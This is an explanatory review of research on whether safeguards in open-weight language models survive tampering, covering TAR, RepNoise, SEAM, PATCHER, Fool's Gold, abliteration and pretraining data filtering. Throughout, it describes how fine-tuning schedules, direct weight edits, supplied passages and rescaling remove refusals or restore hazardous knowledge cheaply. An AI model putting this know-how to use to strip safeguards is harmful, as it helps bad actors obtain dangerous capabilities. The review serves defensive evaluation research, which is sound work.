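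Qi and colleagues also examined RepNoise, a defense that Rosati and several of the same co-authors had published in 2024. It trains a model to turn harmful questions and answers into noise, much like TAR's first step. Its developers reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions. Their attack used the examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the model from the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also removed much of the protection. In the original test, 75.3% of the questions also appeared in the data used for training and attack, although Rosati and colleagues had advised keeping the defender's and the attacker's data separate. The defense did no better when Qi and colleagues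 repeated the attack with separate data.

### The cost in usefulness

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues gave the second TAR model a wider range of tests.

| Test | No defense | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
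| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The mathematics score is partly due to the model's failure to write answers in the required format, but its output was also often nonsense. It gave garbled answers even to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last row uses the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. The model answered more of them than before, so a safeguard against one kind of misuse had weakened its ordinary refusals.

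These scores matter for the claim as well as for the product, because a modification cost is only meaningful if the model stays useful. Here the developer had already given up much of that usefulness. A model that can hardly do arithmetic is less attractive to attackers and legitimate users alike, and few developers would release it.

### The reply and the revised claim

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main findings about TAR and explained two of them in an appendix. The first model was weak to the chat format because the training data meant to be harmless contained a significant amount of the forbidden material. They cleaned the data and trained new models. The other error came from widely used data-loading software, which had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default. As a result, the attacks in their tests presented the examples only in orders already used in training.

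With the seeds corrected, they confirmed that the outcome of a 1,000-update attack varied from run to run, but found that the safeguard held consistently for 500 updates in nearly all their attacks. They stressed that this was still well beyond the 64 updates of the simulated attacks used in training.

This explains why the paper has two different abstracts. According to the August 2024 abstract, adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. The abstract published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has "hundreds of steps" instead. We can tell that the "hundreds" wording came later because the appendix that explains the new tests cites the study by Qi and colleagues.

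The reply leaves part of the criticism unanswered. The new list of 26 attacks omits the schedule that had worked most consistently for Qi and colleagues. The main results are still averages, which Qi and colleagues had objected to. In the original list of 28 attacks, 20 were variations of the same method on the same data, and only two used low-rank adaptation. Both of those succeeded, which mattered more than the many failures but had little effect on the average.

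Qi and colleagues allowed that TAR and RepNoise might still raise an attacker's costs in some cases, and that even a defense against accidental damage would be progress. Their conference abstract cautions against relying too much on these methods "in their current state". They asked defenders to state which modifications a claim covers, report the worst result over several seeds, and design attacks specifically against their own defense. They gave the 15-minute rating of a TL-15 safe as an example of a suitably limited claim.

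### What remained of the bound

The claim that any fine-tuning attack on a TAR model would need at least thousands of updates was wrong from the start, because low-rank adaptation had already succeeded in the TAR paper's own tests. A narrower claim about the other attacks in those tests lasted about four months, from August to December 2024.

The revised claim fairly describes one set of tests, in which most of the listed attacks failed to restore the forbidden knowledge within 500 updates. But Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the defense remains uneven against low-rank adaptation and against some update sizes they did not simulate. An attacker who can choose the method may therefore need fewer than 500 updates.

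The re-test did establish an upper bound on the modification cost. Qi and colleagues estimate that their most consistent attack on the forbidden text took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. They ran it on four H100s, a common data-center GPU. If each performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well below its maximum, the attack takes about 50 minutes of GPU time in total, which costs a few dollars to rent. This excludes the work of finding the right schedule, but the schedule has been public since December 2024.

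TAR may still have increased the attacker's work by a large factor. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a model protected by an earlier unlearning method, the forbidden knowledge began to return in under 20 updates, whereas TAR resisted many similar attacks for 500 updates. But even fifty times as many updates cost very little when fine-tuning a model of this size.

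## Later defenses under longer and broader testing

The December 2024 re-test covered only TAR and RepNoise, and it mostly used slightly changed versions of attacks that the developers had already tried. Researchers have since published many more defenses. In 2026 several groups attacked these for longer and with many more settings, and some of their attacks needed no training. They found that most of the defenses did little to increase the effort an attack takes.

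### Fifteen defenses and the attackers they assume

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning. Twelve rely mainly on what the paper calls anchoring, which tries to stop further training from making the model harmful. The other three rely on self-destruction, which lets the model become harmful but tries to make it lose its general abilities in the process. The self-destructing models of 2022 count as anchoring, despite their name.

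Every defense in the survey includes ordinary training to be safe and useful. The developers' addition to this training takes one of four forms, which Zloczower and colleagues call loss templates.

| Loss template | What the extra training aims for | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The model stays safe after any small change to its weights or internal activity. | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
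| Information removal | The model's internal activity on harmful requests turns into noise, so further training has little to build on. | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Look-ahead | The model keeps a chosen property after a simulated attack. | TAR, the self-destructing models of 2022, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Coupling trap | Any progress on harmful data makes the model worse at harmless tasks. | SEAM, SDD |

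Let *L*_align(θ) be a loss that is low when a model with weights θ is both safe and useful, and let *L*_c(θ) be the part of it that measures usefulness. A developer who wants a robust basin looks for the weights that minimize

max_δ *L*_align(θ + δ) + λ*L*_c(θ),

where δ ranges over a limited set of changes. A developer who uses look-ahead minimizes

*L*_align(θ) + λ*R*(θ′),

where θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack and *R* penalizes whatever the developer does not want to find there. In CTRAP, for example, *R* is high if the attacked model can still hold an ordinary conversation.

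SEAM, which Yuhui Wang and two colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is the most explicit coupling trap. A training update moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces error on the training data. SEAM trains the model so that the directions for harmful and harmless data are as nearly opposite as possible. An attacker who reduces error on harmful examples should then increase it on everything else.

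Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness: the developer has to design against a limited attacker before release, for instance by fixing the size of δ or the length of the simulated attack, but the real attacker decides how long to train. Once the weights have moved far enough, nothing maintains the property that provides the protection, such as the opposition between the two directions in SEAM.

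### Six defenses under a longer attack

To test this argument, Zloczower and colleagues built six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) into four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each update. This made 72 runs of 3,375 updates each. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way.

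At 21 points in each run, the model received 1,000 new harmful requests. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to someone making the request. The model also took a short test of general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

Zloczower and colleagues call the resulting plots cost curves. A cost curve plots the defended model's harmfulness against the amount of training the attacker has done, next to the curve for the undefended model under the same attack. A second plot shows general ability. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had defined resistance in terms of harmfulness after *t* updates, *f*(*t*), which a cost curve measures.

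A curve is more informative than a single figure such as "resisted 500 updates", which depends on how much harmfulness counts as failure and when the tester stopped. With a curve, readers can choose their own threshold and see whether harmfulness was still rising at the end. The gap between the defended and undefended curves shows how much extra work the defense caused, which is what a developer would want to claim. Researchers who study misleading inputs to neural networks have used a similar check for years. Zloczower and colleagues cite 2019 advice that testers should make sure doubling the attacker's effort doesn't increase success, since few realistic attackers could make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

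In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. Even a tiny rise would count as more harmful, so the comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness started to rise at about the same stage as in the undefended model.

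The defenses did not all fail in the same way, as four runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at end | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at end | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, 0.241 at end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

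Attacking Llama 2 defended with Vaccine made the model more harmful without reducing its ability. VAA arguably worked on Qwen3, because the attacked model did little better than guessing. VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defense would have reduced Zephyr's general ability score, which was 0.664 without it, by more than a third before anyone attacked.

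Even the full attack takes little compute. Three passes over 9,000 examples of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) come to fewer than 14 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-weight model on them takes at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. That is slightly less than the attack on TAR by Qi, Wei and colleagues required, and would take under 40 minutes on one H100 at the same speed. A defense that held until the last update would therefore have supported a bound of a few dollars at most.

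Zloczower and colleagues used only one random seed, one dataset and one kind of attack, and they did not test TAR or SEAM. A longer attack might also defeat VAA on Zephyr. Their curves may overstate the cost of a short attack, because the researchers scheduled the size of the updates for the full run, and an attacker who planned to stop early could schedule them differently.

### Forty tries at each attack

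Zloczower and colleagues mainly varied the length of the attack. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the most effective attack settings. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses, each released by the defense's developers. The nine kinds of tampering included harmless fine-tuning, several types of harmful fine-tuning and one attack on the model's internal activity while it runs.

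An automatic search ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Of the five defenses, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Because the judge gives higher scores to more useful answers, some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from poor answers.

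In a preliminary test, the larger model was no safer. Low-rank adaptation on 64 harmful examples raised the score of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models themselves. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models were still largely harmful.

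Some defenses did work against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, no setting of Booster or TAR kept harmfulness below 0.82. A developer might use the weak-attack result to support a claim about customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it doesn't support a claim about attackers.

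The search also affects how a developer should count the budget. Forty trials take up to forty times as much computing as one, but little extra skill, because software runs the search.

### Developers' figures and outsiders' figures

Casper and colleagues compared claims of tamper resistance with later tests by others. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the finding, papers that introduce a defense often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of updates, but the best result in outside tests is several hundred.

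A later comparison found an even lower figure. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured recovery steps, the number of updates an attacker needs to restore suppressed knowledge. The group includes developers of RepNoise, one of the defenses tested. At each of five learning rates, they fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology until the models correctly answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions. The table gives average recovery steps for some of the methods, with each learning rate as a multiple of the lowest.

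| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM (unlearning) | over 510 | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

Runs marked "over 510" apparently reached their limit before the knowledge came back. A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate could truthfully report that TAR resists more than 500 updates, the figure in its developers' revised claim, but an attacker would choose one of the higher rates and need about 66. At the four higher rates, TAR increased the number of updates needed by a factor of three to seven, more than the other methods in the table did, but at the three highest rates this added only about fifty updates.

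The highest of these learning rates was not always the best for the attacker, so a developer can't rely on testing only an extreme setting. The modification cost depends on the lowest number in each row, and nobody knows in advance which setting will produce it. This also explains much of the gap between developers' and outsiders' figures, because a developer who averages results from a handful of settings will usually report a higher number than someone who looks for the minimum.

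### Removing refusals without training

All the figures so far count training updates, but an attacker doesn't have to train the model. People also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, a procedure called abliteration. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that abliteration takes minutes on consumer hardware and needs no specially prepared data, and that altered copies of nearly every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release.

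In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) tried this edit on versions of Llama 3.1 8B protected by SEAM, TAR, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. All five defenses made harmful fine-tuning less successful, TAR by 26%, but all remained vulnerable to the edit.

Kuo and colleagues then developed another defense, ART, which simulates the edit during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On its own, ART made the edit 34% less successful and did nothing against fine-tuning. A model with both TAR and ART still answered 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 67% after the edit, which needs no training.

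Some attacks leave the weights unchanged. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests in which attackers manipulated only the prompt or the internal activity of three models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Both methods substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. They are not always the strongest attacks, though. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the attack on internal activity had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

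Let *C* again be the cost of the cheapest method that defeats a safeguard. With several routes available,

*C* = min(*C*_fine-tuning, *C*_editing, *C*_prompting, …).

If a new defense raises the cost of fine-tuning from $2 to $2,000 but a direct edit still costs $1, *C* is still $1. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning can make a claim about fine-tuning, but not about the cost of removing refusals. Removing refusals gives an attacker much less if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Kuo and colleagues likewise conclude that simple attacks will keep working on models that still have the harmful knowledge.

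### PATCHER: longer simulated attacks

One way to defend against longer attacks is to simulate them during training. This takes a lot of compute with TAR, which runs a new simulated attack for every adjustment to the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, introduces PATCHER, a method that uses each simulated attack many times.

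PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, the developers fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 updates, and then subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference, δ, is the attack vector. In the defense stage, they make 1,000 updates to the original model to minimize

α · *L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · *L*(θ),

where *L* is the error on examples of safe answers and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack vector added. They repeat the two stages 15 times. This took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

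The group also derived a bound on the error that comes from simulating an attack of the wrong length. Let σ be the relative difference between the adjustment that PATCHER makes and the ideal one. Under assumptions about how smoothly the losses change, and ignoring smaller terms,

σ ≤ η[*M*₋*T*_test + *M*₊*G*(*T*_test − *T*_train)].

Here *T*_train is the length of the simulated attack, *T*_test is the length of the real one, η is the learning rate, and *M*₋, *M*₊ and *G* are constants that describe the losses. A longer simulation reduces the second term, which is the argument for PATCHER. But the attacker chooses *T*_test, and the first term grows with *T*_test even if the simulation is equally long. The formula describes how good the training is but doesn't give a minimum cost for an attack.

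In the main test, the developers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 updates on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. After this attack, the model fully answered 53% to 68% fewer harmful requests with PATCHER than with ordinary safety training, depending on the set of requests. The developers then tried to break PATCHER with other data, learning rates and methods. The table gives averages over three sets of requests.

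| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51% | 21% |
| Main test, on Llama 3 8B | 77% | 46% |
| Different harmful data | 57% | 48% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 80% | 64% |
| Low-rank adaptation, higher learning rate | 74% | 63% |

PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in every row, apparently without the heavy loss of ability seen with TAR. But changing the learning rate was enough to get answers to nearly two-thirds of harmful requests, and with Llama 3 the main test got answers to almost half. All these figures come from the developers, who, to their credit, published the attacks that worked. They also released their code, so other groups can run their own searches.

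The same experiments show that tests of someone else's defense can be too harsh. The group limited TAR to 250 rounds of training to match the budget of the other methods. In the main test, their TAR version of the small Qwen model answered 88% of harmful requests after the attack, far more than the model with ordinary safety training. They ran out of memory when applying TAR to Llama 3 8B, so they used the model that TAR's developers had released. It answered 74%, slightly less than the 77% for ordinary safety training. The Qwen and Llama models differ in other ways too, but testing a weak reproduction of a defense may reveal little about how well the original works.

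### Fool's Gold: false answers after an attack

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals. A model with his defense, Fool's Gold, behaves normally until that happens, then answers dangerous questions fluently but gets critical details wrong. The aim is to make the attacked model untrustworthy, since acting on a wrong answer about chemical or biological weapons can waste a great deal of time and money.

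The training again simulates the attack. With refusals temporarily removed, the model learns to give plausible answers that each contain a critical mistake. In its normal state, it learns to keep refusing and to answer harmless questions as before.

Russinovich tested eight models on chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to an AI judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. A human expert who checked a sample was stricter than the judge about the remaining answers, including those from undefended models. Adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated gain.

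An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers. If the mistakes vary while the correct details recur, the correct version will win a vote. Russinovich tried this with 64 answers to each of 24 questions.

| Model | Flawed answers, undefended | Flawed answers, defended | Correct procedure recovered from 64 answers, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
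| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

For Qwen3.5-27B, the defense makes single answers unreliable but adds little work beyond asking repeatedly. Outside information also weakens it. When Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on answers from another model without refusals, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for an undefended model. Fool's Gold doesn't work if an undefended version of the same model is already public, and it isn't designed to stop people who get around refusals with prompts.

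As with PATCHER, these results come from the developer. Russinovich has not released any defended model, so outsiders would have to repeat the training to test one.

Fool's Gold could not support a claim that refusals are hard to remove, because it doesn't make removing them any harder. It could support a claim about how hard it is to get a reliable answer once they are removed, which depends less on computing power than on how well the attacker can check facts. The false answers can also be dangerous. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers were potentially more hazardous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Someone who downloaded an altered copy without knowing its history could receive these answers.

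## Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

TAR, RepNoise and most other defenses start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker's fine-tuning only has to bring it back. Data filtering leaves the dangerous material out of the text a model is first trained on, so the attacker has to teach it to the model. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, which suggests a safeguard at this stage could last longer. In tests so far, filtered models have usually taken more fine-tuning to compromise than models with safeguards added afterwards, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

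### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) describes several language models trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological threats. The team came from the research lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

A pretraining collection has hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to be cheap. The group's version works in two stages:

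1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms picks out suspicious documents. A language model compiled the list from 15,231 scientific papers on threat-related biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data, and about 92% of documents did.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest and estimates whether each one really deals with the forbidden subject.

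In tests on labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues therefore compared two filters. The strong filter drops everything the blocklist flags, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of training, but in the final stage it uses the classifier to put harmless documents back. Even when they used both the blocklist and the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

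Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach that total. The models are weaker than popular open-weight models of similar size, and they had no chat or refusal training.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers had also used. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the group made two tests that are less open to such shortcuts. One keeps 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

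| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

When the test scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did somewhat better on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still rule out some options. Filtering barely changed general knowledge scores, whereas TAR had lowered them by about ten points. But the unfiltered model also scored low on the subject, so filtering could lower its score by only about 8 to 12 points.

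### Ten thousand updates

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the forbidden subject. Two passes through the papers totaled 305 million tokens and took about 10,000 updates. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with low-rank adaptation.

They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking. They left out TAR because it was expensive and hard to train reliably, and had done poorly in other groups' tests.

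Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This may be the more useful result for a claim about accidental change, since a customer who fine-tunes on unrelated text can't restore knowledge that the model never had.

The 10,000 updates are the length of the attack, not a measurement of how much training would restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that this number "is not a very large amount". The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one run needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 14 times as many as the most consistent attack on TAR, but still a small amount of compute.

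O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that the cost of data will hinder attackers. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, so collecting good fine-tuning material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. This evidence is thin, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless stand-in, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data.

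### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. An attacker who can find the right document therefore doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

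Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous passages that an attacker supplied, so the group combined it with filtering. The combination also did better against some other attacks, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the passage could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is reasonable for a weak model that only repeats what it has just read, but a strong one might explain a paper its user can't follow or combine several papers into a plan.

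The group also tried teaching the models false biology by mixing papers rewritten to contain errors into the final stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology text made the models better at guessing answers.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a document contains a dangerous paragraph, a document filter either keeps the paragraph or discards the harmless pages around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

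The study tested two versions of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. Token removal does the same and also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure what the models knew at release, and restoring the missing knowledge took far less work than one might expect from them.

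To measure how much training it takes to undo the filtering, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this point fastest. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that turns a finished model's internal activity on the forbidden subject into noise. For models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many.

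The result for document filtering is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found filtering over ten times as resistant to tampering as safeguards added after pretraining. The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the results. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about specialist facts, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which depends partly on style and vocabulary. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* was also set to miss very little, and the two studies compared filtering with different safeguards. Because of such differences, a developer can't apply a multiplier from one study to another model.

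### DETER: suppression during pretraining

Filtering discards dangerous documents, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of them as examples of what a model should not learn. Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

They first removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the tokens in the collection. Then, after every 50 ordinary training updates, they made one update in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical part of the removed text. This method, called gradient ascent, tends to damage general abilities when applied to a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these updates limited the damage.

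The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. RMU was applied after document filtering.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
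| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Even with the factor of 20 at the largest size, the attack needs little data or compute. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. The attacker's 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of that total. By the same rule as before, the attack takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the speed assumed for the attack on TAR, one GPU would need about 43 seconds, compared with 2 seconds against filtering alone.

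The attacker may not have recovered everything by then. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining. The DETER models had long since caught up with the unfiltered models at predicting medical papers, but they were still worse on medical questions than the models with document filtering alone, though no longer worse than the token-filtered models.

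DETER has a setting for the strength of suppression. Raising it at first adds resistance with little harm to general performance, but beyond a certain point it adds hardly any more resistance and the harm grows. A developer therefore can't keep increasing resistance with this setting the way the owner of an RSA key can by choosing a longer key. The maximum resistance was higher for larger models.

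The evidence comes from one pretraining run at each model size and covers only one subject. The largest DETER model also used weaker suppression than the others, and the token-filtered model it is compared with used a heavier filter, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

### How resistance changes with model size

Larger models lose more from filtering. Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, whether documents or tokens were filtered. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and larger models, up to 3 billion weights, tended to lose more.

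In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens to retrain, in proportion to their pretraining, whichever safeguard they had. RMU weakened fastest with size, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew even though filtering also became proportionally easier to undo.

The DETER figures allow a rough calculation of the same effect. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of weights grew about ninefold, while the tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million (about 0.006% of pretraining) to 0.10 million (about 0.0005%). Each token takes more computing in a larger model, so the attacker's total computing still rose about sevenfold. The developer's rose about 80-fold, because a larger model also trains on more text. With document filtering alone, the attacker's computing therefore shrinks as a share of the developer's as models grow.

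DETER did better. The number of tokens needed to undo it rose more than fivefold across the four model sizes, staying between 0.01% and 0.02% of pretraining. If that share held for a much larger model, the modification cost would grow roughly in proportion to the cost of pretraining. Nobody has tested this beyond about a billion weights, and Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that the trend continues or applies to truly hazardous subjects.

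How ignorant a model seems at release also does little to predict how long it will stay ignorant. At the two largest sizes, the RMU models did worse than the DETER models on medical questions before the attack, yet an attacker needed at most about a tenth as many tokens to undo RMU. Glarou and Jaggi found something similar when they compared two ways of keeping running statistics during training. One raised the error on medical papers more than 20 times as much as the other, but both took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to undo.

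### The rescaling experiment

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether filtering had made the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant to tampering at all. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they wrote that the published results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Their argument relies on reparameterization, which rewrites the weights so that the model answers exactly as before but responds differently to further training.

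The rewriting uses a feature of attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the others. For each pair of tokens, the network computes two lists of numbers, a query *q* and a key *k*, and multiplies them together. If someone multiplies all the weights behind the queries by a number α and divides all the weights behind the keys by α, the changes cancel:

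(α*q*) · (*k*/α) = *q* · *k*.

The model's answers stay the same, but fine-tuning now changes its keys faster and its queries more slowly. The keys are α times as sensitive to a change in their weights. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so it also changes these weights α times as much. Each update therefore moves the keys α² times as far as before, and the queries 1/α² times as far. With α = 8, these factors are 64 and 1/64.

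Rosati and colleagues applied this to the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one, then fine-tuned each on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions. They held out another 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column gives the median number of updates before a model first answered 60% of the training questions correctly.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% |
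|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster (α = 8) | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly (α = 1/24) | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling, which takes a single pass over part of the weights and needs no data, brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It can also make an unfiltered model look resistant. After rescaling, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered model, despite having been trained on all the dangerous text. The paper also proves that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

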